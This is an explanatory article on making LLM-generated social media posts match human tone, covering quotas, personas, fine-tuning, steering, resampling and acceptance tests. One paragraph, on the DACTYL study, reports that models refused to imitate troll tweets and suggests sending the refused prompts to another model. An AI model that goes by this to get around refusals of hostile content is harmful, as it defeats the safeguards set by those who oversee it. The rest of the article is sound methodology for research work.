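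This doesn't show that tone quotas fail, because most of the prompts did not impose a strict one. A group based on a topic could contain both praise and complaints, in whatever proportion the model produced. A stricter quota would assign a tone to each post. Models can follow such assignments when the labels are factual. In *Design and evaluation of an agentic workflow for crisis-related synthetic tweet datasets* (2026), even models with about a billion parameters wrote earthquake tweets that matched an assigned location and level of damage, although a checking program had to send some back with feedback.

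Setting quotas also requires counting human posts. When Tripto and colleagues had GPT-5.2 invent the groups for newer videos without seeing any comments, the overall difference from people's comments was about as large as before. This is encouraging for subjects nobody has posted about yet, but the result again combines tone with many other features.

### Describing the writer, adding examples and adding earlier posts

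Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) compared the more laborious options in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* by adding them to the prompt one at a time. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, wrote one-sentence replies to real messages as 250 users of X, 492 users of the Reddit forum r/politics, and 59 groups of similar Bluesky accounts, with 20 replies for each user or group. Eight of the models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was Llama 3.1 70B. Four were base models and five were instruction-tuned.

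The simplest prompt contained only an instruction to write a short reply to the message. The next one added a persona, a description of the user's interests and style that GPT-4o had written from the user's real replies. The third added ten of those replies as examples. The fourth added earlier posts by the user that a search program had retrieved because they were similar to the message. In the fifth setup, the researchers also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on people's real replies.

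The main score was how often a separate classifier could tell a model's replies from people's. A lower score is better, and 50% would mean the classifier did no better than guessing. With the persona prompt, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model and platform.

| Addition | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Persona | Almost none, or slightly higher |
| Ten example replies | About 2 to 6 points lower |
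| Retrieved earlier posts | About 2 to 10 points lower again |
| Fine-tuning | Mixed, with large rises for some models |

For most models, the best setup lowered detection accuracy by about 10 points compared with the persona prompt, and by 15 to 20 in a few cases. Fine-tuning helped some instruction-tuned models but often made base models easier to detect. Since the researchers always added the options in the same order, the results don't show how well retrieved posts would work without the examples.

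#### Did the tone improve?

The classifier's accuracy measures how closely the model's posts resemble people's posts overall. A model could lower that accuracy by using fewer hashtags while its posts stayed just as cheerful, so tone needs to be measured separately.

Pagan and colleagues used Empath, a program that counts words in 194 categories, such as affection, politics and positive emotion. With the persona prompt, all nine models differed significantly from people on Reddit in at least 12 of the 20 categories where differences were most common. On X, about 15 to 20 categories often differed. In the best setups, only seven categories still differed on X, and only for three of the models. On Bluesky, the number fell from about 20 to about 15, and five models still differed from people. Differences on Reddit also decreased, but more remained than on the other platforms. Categories such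 as optimism and affection mostly stopped differing.

However, the models' posts still differed from people's in positive emotion on Bluesky and X, and in negative emotion on Reddit. Pagan and colleagues don't report whether the models used too many of these emotional words or too few. A toxicity score also became more useful for telling models from people on X and Reddit. Toxicity didn't necessarily become less realistic, because a feature gains importance when the other features become less useful for identifying the model.

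The platforms are also hard to compare because their samples differ in size, with 9,840 human replies from Reddit, 5,000 from X and 1,180 from Bluesky. Smaller differences can be statistically significant in a larger sample, so Reddit's remaining differences could be smaller than Bluesky's. To find out whether examples reduce the positivity gap, one would have to score the sentiment of the replies after each step.

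#### Base models

The base models' posts were the hardest to tell from people's, which fits the idea that training a model as an assistant makes its posts less human. In the base models' best setups, the classifier was right 75% to 85% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the small ones.

A base model's posts can look more human overall without having a more human tone. Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus, both base models, were among the models that used the most word categories differently from people under the persona prompt. They were also two of the three models whose posts still differed from people's on X in the best setups.

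#### Sounding human and saying the same thing

The prompts that made replies sound more human also made them less similar in meaning to the user's real replies. Pagan and colleagues scored this similarity on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The median score fell from 0.34 with the persona prompt to 0.28 with the best setups on Bluesky, from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit, and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X.

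This may be because a bland reply restates the message it answers, and so shares a subject with almost any human reply. A joke or a jab sounds more like a person but is unlikely to be the same one the user made. The study doesn't report how similar two people's replies to the same message would be, so it is hard to judge how low these figures are. The loss matters for predicting what a particular person will say, but less for a collection of posts, where the proportions of topics and tones are more important than any single match.

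#### Choosing descriptions and examples

Sahler and Jentzsch also found that most of the personas they tried, including "an expert in expressing emotions", lowered the score for matching the requested emotion.

A persona written by a language model can widen the gap. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that the more detail a model added to a description, the more positive the description became. The descriptions often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship. A short list of facts about a real person, including any hardships, such as debt or a bad back, is a safer basis for the prompt.

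Adding examples to the prompt can raise or lower the score, depending on the examples. In Sahler and Jentzsch's test, six human-written examples, one for each emotion, raised the score from 0.74 to 0.79. Six model-written examples lowered it to 0.61, and the model copied their emojis and hashtags as well as their emotion. Six examples by a different person, written for another question, also lowered it, to 0.65. The choice of examples made a bigger difference than whether the prompt had any, so it is worth trying several sets before relying on one.

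Hostile examples in a prompt can also lead a model to refuse. *DACTYL* (2025) put five tweets by internet trolls in each prompt, and models often refused to write another. It then removed every human tweet that scored above 0.1 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. This reduces refusals but leaves the model no angry tweets to imitate. Someone who needs angry posts would do better to keep the examples, record the refusals, and try the refused prompts on another model.

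### A plan for 1,000 posts

Suppose someone needs 1,000 tweets like the human election tweets from the 2024 study. The following plan combines the options with the best evidence, though no study has tested it as a whole.

1. **Split the human tweets.** Keep half for the final comparison and use the other half for the steps below.
2. **Set the quotas.** The human proportions give 322 positive, 211 neutral and 467 negative tweets.
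3. **Divide the negative tweets by kind.** Read 100 of the human ones. If 40 are angry, 35 worried and 25 sarcastic, ask for 187 angry, 163 worried and 117 sarcastic tweets.
4. **Base each prompt on a real tweet.** Draw a human tweet with the required tone and note its topic, its length and whether it contains a link. This keeps grim topics in the collection and stops the model from pairing every tone with the same few subjects.
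5. **Add material by real people.** Include about ten tweets by the same person, or by similar people if there aren't enough, and two or three on the topic. Leave out the tweet that the prompt is based on, so that the model can't copy it.
6. **Ask for one tweet at a time.** Name the platform, which helped GPT-3.5-turbo on Reddit, and keep the temperature the same throughout.
7. **Run a trial.** Generate 100 tweets for each tone, score them with the tool that scored the human tweets, and read some of them.

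A prompt for one of the angry tweets might read: "Write the tweet this person would post about petrol prices before the election. They are angry, about 7 out of 10. Use about 20 words. Stop once they have made the complaint." A prompt for a neutral one might specify a notice that the polling stations open at seven, followed by a link.

The trial shows how often the model delivers the tone that the prompt requests. These results are invented:

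| Tone requested | Scored positive (%) | Scored neutral (%) | Scored negative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Neutral | 35 | 60 | 5 |
| Negative | 5 | 10 | 85 |

With these rates, the quotas in step 2 would give about 403 positive tweets (0.95 × 322 + 0.35 × 211 + 0.05 × 467), 189 neutral ones and 408 negative ones. The positivity gap would still be 8 points.

Adjusting the quotas can compensate for this. Solving the same kind of equation for all three tones together, with the human proportions as the target, gives 221 positive, 244 neutral and 535 negative requests. But each rate from a trial of 100 tweets can be off by up to 10 percentage points, so the proportions need checking again after the first few hundred tweets.

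Adjusting the quotas suits only small misses. It corrects the totals by counting neutral tweets that came out positive as positive ones, but a polling notice that turned into a cheerful appeal to vote may not resemble anything a happy person would post. If the model often misses a tone, the prompt for that tone needs revising first.

### Signs that the plan has failed

The proportions can be right even when the posts are not, so some of the checks have to look inside each tone.

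A model told to be negative may repeat the same few complaints and swear words. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) found 390 different insults in a collection of toxic texts by people, and less variety in the models' versions. Qwen3-32B used a single swear word more than 15,000 times, over twice as often as people used their most common one. Researchers can check for this repetition by counting the most common phrases and the different complaints in equal numbers of human and generated negative posts. Putting more varied examples and more specific topics in the prompt may reduce it.

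Another sign is a complaint that ends in hope, such as "but together we can fix this". Posts that models wrote as disabled people often ended this way. Models also add unrequested approval in other kinds of writing. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, compared with 44 of 192 by people. The prompt had not asked for a verdict, and Llama often put its recommendation at the end. A classifier that scores whole posts may still label a complaint with a hopeful ending as negative, so it helps to score the last sentence separately and compare that score with those for the last sentences of human posts.

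Generated posts may also include too few neutral ones, as they did on all six platforms in the 2025 study by Tari and colleagues. If a trial produces friendly announcements instead of the neutral posts requested, the word "neutral" is probably too vague. It is better to name what people's neutral posts contain, such as a headline with a link, a question about opening hours or a match score.

Finally, the generated posts may be too negative. Nudo and colleagues found that some models given past tweets by partisan users became more toxic than those users, and combining angry examples with an instruction to be angry could have the same effect. Comparing the most negative tenth of the generated posts with the most negative tenth of the human ones will show whether the generated posts are too harsh and whether furious complaints are missing. If the generated posts are too harsh, the first thing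 to try is removing the instruction about anger and keeping the examples.

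## Changing the model or correcting the output

If the posts are still too cheerful after several revisions of the prompt, one can use another model, train the model on human posts, adjust its internal activity as it writes, or discard some of the cheerful posts. These options all take more work than rewording a prompt and require human posts as a target.

### Trying another model

In 2024, Tari and colleagues suggested that other models might be better than GPT-3.5-turbo at tasks that need a broad range of sentiment. In their later study, Gemini's average positivity gap was about 7 points smaller than GPT-4o's. Switching models is most worthwhile when the current one refuses hostile material or keeps missing a tone that is plainly stated in the prompt. It is less likely to help when the posts lack links, since all three models in that study left out most of the links.

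Published rankings are of little help in choosing a model with a small gap. Most of them measure problem-solving or which answers users like best, and a preference for pleasant answers is one of the suspected causes of the gap. A model's results on one platform also may not carry over to another. Claude 3.5 Haiku had both the smallest gap in that study, on Reddit, and the largest, on YouTube.

A trial on one's own data is a better way to choose a model. Each candidate writes about 300 posts from the same prompts and example posts, and one tool scores them all. Refusals and near-copies of the examples should count against a model, because both can distort its sentiment shares.

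The winner of such a trial will usually look better than it is. Suppose half of the posts from each of five models are positive. In samples of 300 posts per model, the measured shares will typically be off by about 3 points, and the lowest share, the winner's, will be about 3.4 points too low on average. The winner therefore needs to be tested on a fresh sample before anyone relies on its score.

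### Fine-tuning on human posts

Each fine-tuning example pairs a request with a post that a person wrote, and training makes the model more likely to produce that post. If 47% of the posts that fit a request are negative, the model predicts them best by giving negative posts a probability of 47%. In principle, fine-tuning therefore teaches the human mix of tones along with the wording, though a few thousand examples may not be enough to undo the effects of earlier training.

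Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, fine-tuned four models on 800 or 2,000 tweets from 2019. GPT-4o summarised the topic and stance of each tweet, and the models learned to write the tweet from the summary. Training cost between $0.03 for the smallest model and $26 for GPT-4o, and took between ten minutes and three hours.

The researchers then had the original and fine-tuned models write tweets from summaries of 11,000 other human tweets on 11 controversial subjects, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. The table shows averages before and after fine-tuning. Higher scores for offensive language and emojis mean more of each. Emoji scores are included for the two GPT models only.

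| Writer | Offensive language | Emojis | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.021 | 0.007 | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 → 0.021 | 0.071 → 0.011 | 210 → 150 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.009 → 0.022 | 0.083 → 0.012 | 230 → 150 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.011 → 0.020 | – | 270 → 140 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.011 → 0.019 | – | 270 → 160 |

The original models' scores for offensive language were about half the human level or slightly lower, and fine-tuning brought all four models within about 10% of it. About 3.5% of the human tweets contained a swear word. The original models rarely swore, but the fine-tuned ones swore about as often as people. The training tweets were mild enough to pass OpenAI's moderation filters, so it seems that the models had kept the vocabulary and that even mild examples were enough to make them use it.

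These results don't show that fine-tuning closes the positivity gap. Dawkins and colleagues compared dozens of features but not sentiment, and swearing can also express delight. But one of their examples suggests that the original models had a problem with tone. A man had tweeted sarcastically that feminism might not allow him to comment on women's issues. GPT-4o, working from a summary that called the author sceptical or critical, wrote a tweet that ended, "Let's all learn from each other and make a difference together."

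Fine-tuning also teaches a model features of the training posts that don't suit the task. GPT-4o's hashtag score fell from 0.060 to 0.029 after fine-tuning, further from the human score of 0.071. The training tweets were on random topics, whereas researchers had found many of the human tweets used for comparison by searching for hashtags.

The *PNAS Nexus* study of rewritten tweets provides the most direct evidence on sentiment. The models made tweets more neutral even when told to preserve the original sentiment, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*. After fine-tuning, their text came closer to the sentiment patterns of human writing, but the article doesn't give the size of the improvement.

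Two other studies found mixed results for fine-tuning in general. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) fine-tuned four models on social media data because assistants are more pleasant than people online. The models then did better on average on SimBench, a test of how well a model reproduces human answers. The exception was Minitaur, which was already built to imitate human cognition and did about the same or slightly worse. In the nine-model study of replies described earlier, fine-tuning made some models' posts easier to distinguish from people's.

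The best training posts come from the platform, period and topics that the generated posts should match. The final comparison should use posts by people whose posts were not used for training, or a model could do well by learning a few users' habits. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) trains on 3,800 users in each language and tests on 650 others. The training requests can leave out tone if the model is meant to learn the human proportions, or state it if the model will have to meet tone quotas. A fine-tuned model may also repeat its training posts almost word for word, so the output should be checked for near-copies, especially if the dataset will be shared.

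### Steering the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. Steering changes these numbers while the model writes. This requires access to the model's internals, so it works with models that anyone can download, but not with those available only through a company's interface.

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, steered an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions. They ran about 54,000 labelled Reddit comments through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion. Subtracting the average for the other emotions gave a direction for, say, anger. At every layer and every word, they then applied this formula:

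steered activation = original activation + λ × direction

The researchers tried steering strengths (λ) from 0 to 0.35 and had 190 people rate the texts for emotional intensity and clarity. A strength of about 0.15 reliably made the emotion stronger while keeping the text understandable.

The effect of steering depended heavily on the emotion. Steering strength accounted for 62% of the variation in intensity ratings for disgust that other factors didn't explain, compared with 54% for fear and only 4% for surprise. There were 5,839 comments expressing surprise and fewer than 900 each for disgust and fear, so a lack of examples can't explain the weak effect for surprise.

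*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that increasing the steering strength made a trait more pronounced up to a point, then less so. Some kinds of behaviour were much easier to steer than others. How clearly a model's activations separated the examples of a behaviour did not predict whether steering would work, so it has to be tested for each tone.

Steering every post by the same amount is risky, because steering strong enough to lower the share of positive posts to the human level might also turn neutral posts negative. It makes more sense to combine steering with tone quotas and steer only the posts that are supposed to be angry or afraid.

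Steering might also help when a model's negative posts express disappointment but never fury. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each of four tones and removes the part that lies along the general negative-to-positive direction. Adding what remains should change the tone of a complaint without turning it into praise. The experiment's prompts specified the event and its outcome, so the method may be harder to apply to posts whose content is less controlled.

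Directions found in English text may not work in other languages. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) raises this problem for languages such as Javanese and Hausa, and instead derives its directions from lists of positive and negative words in several languages. Anyone steering captions like those of the Dutch influencers should test the Dutch-language ones separately.

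#### Replacing one sentence

Sometimes only part of a post is too cheerful, such as a hopeful last line after a complaint. *SENSESHIFT* offers a way to replace a single sentence. Its developers took stories and restaurant and other reviews, put each sentence's VADER score (rounded to the nearest 0.1) in front of it, and trained a small network to fill in hidden words. To change a sentence, a user hides its words and enters a new score, and the network writes replacements that fit the text on both sides.

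The network has at most 395 million parameters, yet it matched target scores better than prompting, steering and fine-tuned models many times its size. Training and testing both used VADER scores, so the network may partly have learned VADER's quirks. But eight people who compared 100 pairs of sentences also preferred its matches to those of a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have tried it on social media posts.

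### Resampling

Resampling leaves the model alone. One generates more posts than necessary, labels their sentiment, and keeps posts with each label in proportion to this ratio:

human share / generated share

The label with the largest ratio determines the cost, because every post with that label has to stay. Getting 1,000 posts takes 1,000 times the largest ratio. These are the figures for two of the 2024 collections by Tari and colleagues:

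| Collection | Label | Human posts (%) | Generated posts (%) | Ratio | Generated posts to keep (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election tweets | Positive | 32.2 | 57.0 | 0.56 | 36 |
| | Neutral | 21.1 | 13.5 | 1.56 | 98 |
| | Negative | 46.8 | 29.5 | 1.59 | 100 |
| Instagram captions | Positive | 67.5 | 94.7 | 0.71 | 11 |
| | Neutral | 29.2 | 4.6 | 6.35 | 100 |
| | Negative | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4.71 | 74 |

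To keep 1,000 tweets, one would have to generate about 1,590 and discard nearly 600, almost all of them positive. Keeping 1,000 Instagram captions would require generating about 6,300, because the model so rarely writes neutral ones.

The Instagram figure is also uncertain because only 46 of the 1,000 generated captions were neutral. Allowing for sampling error, the number of captions that would have to be generated could be from about 5,000 to nearly 9,000. Asking for neutral captions directly would take fewer requests, about 580 if half the responses were neutral.

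#### What resampling cannot repair

Resampling fixes the problem completely only if the model differs from people just in how often it writes positive, neutral and negative posts. Usually the posts within each class differ too. Dawkins and colleagues noticed, for example, that Llama 3 8B began many of its complaints with "Can't believe". Discarding positive posts leaves those complaints unchanged and makes them a larger part of the collection. Resampling also can't add furious posts if the model never writes them.

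Missing topics cause the same difficulty. Resampling by topic and sentiment together is possible, but the number of posts that must be generated rises quickly. If angry posts about abortion make up 5% of the human collection and 0.5% of the generated one, keeping 1,000 posts requires generating 10,000. Resampling also cannot supply a topic that the model never writes about.

Resampling also depends on the accuracy of the labels. Suppose that 322 of 1,000 posts in each collection are labeled positive, but that label is right for 90% of the human posts and 75% of the generated ones. Then about 290 of the human posts and 242 of the generated ones are really positive, a difference of almost 5 points even though the label counts are equal.

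Errors this large are realistic. In *COVID-19 Public Health Communication on X (Formerly Twitter)*, the best of three classifiers agreed with human coders on 74% of tweets. In *Identifying Patient Sentiment in Atopic Dermatitis Treatment*, which used Reddit comments about eczema drugs, accuracy was 82% for GPT-4o, 56% for a small neural network and 38% for VADER.

Scoring the resampled posts with the same tool would show a perfect match, because that tool's scores determined which posts were kept. The check has to use human labels or a different tool.

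### Adjusting the scores afterwards

Researchers may want to know how positive people's posts were before a language model polished them. The *PNAS Nexus* team proposed estimating this from the polished text. Warwick Business School's *How Generative AI Distorts Human Sentiment* describes an earlier version of the idea, which predicts a tweet's original sentiment from the sentiment of its rephrased version.

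The simplest version uses the formula given earlier for rewrites, in which the new tone is *a* + *b* × the original tone. A researcher has a model rewrite posts whose originals are available, scores both versions and estimates *a* and *b*. For other rewritten posts, the estimate is then

original score ≈ (new score − *a*) / *b*

With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.75, a rewritten post that scores +0.5 becomes +0.6 again, and one that scores −0.4 becomes −0.6.

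The correction works only if the researcher knows which posts a model has edited. It would change an unedited post's score from +0.6 to +0.73. The values of *a* and *b* also depend on the model and its instructions, and on a real platform nobody has a record of which ones each person used. Estimates for single posts will often be wrong even when the average is right, because two originals with different scores can have the same score after rewriting.

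ScienceBlog reports that the team's predictive models successfully recovered the original sentiment, but it doesn't give their accuracy. Hostility may be harder to recover, judging by the polishing experiments described earlier. The correction changes the sentiment score and not the text, so it doesn't help anyone who needs realistic posts to read, share or use in a simulation.

### An acceptance test

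Anyone planning to use a generated collection should first decide how large a gap is tolerable, then test whether the real gap is smaller. A small sample can miss a big difference, so finding "no significant difference" from people's posts isn't enough. With 50 generated posts and 50 posts by people, a gap of 15 points may not be significant.

A stricter test requires the whole confidence interval for the gap to lie within the tolerance:

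1. Set the tolerance, say 5 points in either direction, before looking at the results.
2. Generate fresh posts with the final model, prompt and corrections.
3. Score them alongside human posts that played no part in choosing the prompt, training the model or setting quotas.
4. Calculate the gap and its 90% confidence interval.
5. Accept the collection only if both ends of the interval are between −5 and +5.

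A 90% interval is the usual choice for this kind of test. With it, a collection whose true gap is exactly at the limit will pass only about 5% of the time. With 1,000 posts on each side and about a third of them positive, the margin is just over 3.4 points, so the observed gap must be below about 1.5 points. A 95% interval would lower that maximum to about 0.9 points.

Even if the true gap were zero, the collection would fail about 45% of the time by chance. The table shows how many posts a collection with no true gap needs for a 90% chance of passing.

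| Tolerance (points) | Posts needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 10 | 470 |
| 5 | 1,900 |
| 2 | 11,800 |
| 1 | 47,200 |

These numbers hold only if the posts are independent, so the test needs more posts when a model writes several per request. The neutral and negative shares should pass the same test. A collection that fails needs a correction before it is sampled and tested again, because a bad collection with a 5% chance of passing each test has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

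It is also worth having carefully chosen people label a few hundred of the posts. According to ScienceBlog, the *PNAS Nexus* paper reports that 33–46% of workers use language models for text annotation tasks, so some labels from hired workers may come from a model.

#### Different uses, different tolerances

A tolerance of 10 points or more may be fine for training a classifier, because developers can generate extra negative examples or give them more weight. It matters more that tone doesn't predict the label. If all the sarcastic posts in a training set are cheerful and all the sincere ones are gloomy, the classifier may learn to detect cheerfulness rather than sarcasm. Developers therefore need to measure the gap separately for sarcastic and sincere posts, and the final test is how well the classifier does on real posts.

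A simulated debate needs a smaller tolerance if participants respond strongly to one another's tone. By the earlier formula for chains of replies, a shift of *a* points in net sentiment per reply grows to *a* / (1 − *b*), where *b* is the fraction of tone that carries over. If an error of 10 points at the end of a debate is acceptable, the tolerance per reply is 2 points when *b* is 0.8 and almost 8 when *b* is about 0.23, the value estimated for Moltbook. The angriest posts need their own check, since a few of them can start most of the quarrels.

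Estimating opinion is the most demanding use, because any error in the posts carries over into the result. A 5-point gap is too large for a study meant to detect a 3-point change in public mood, and even a 1-point gap would be a third of the change. Sentiment is also an imperfect measure of opinion. In *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach for assessing the accuracy*, a sentiment model found only 43% of the tweets that opposed public health measures, and a language model found 63%.

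Checking generated posts to within 1 point would take about 47,000 human posts on the same subject, which would be enough to estimate opinion without the generated posts.
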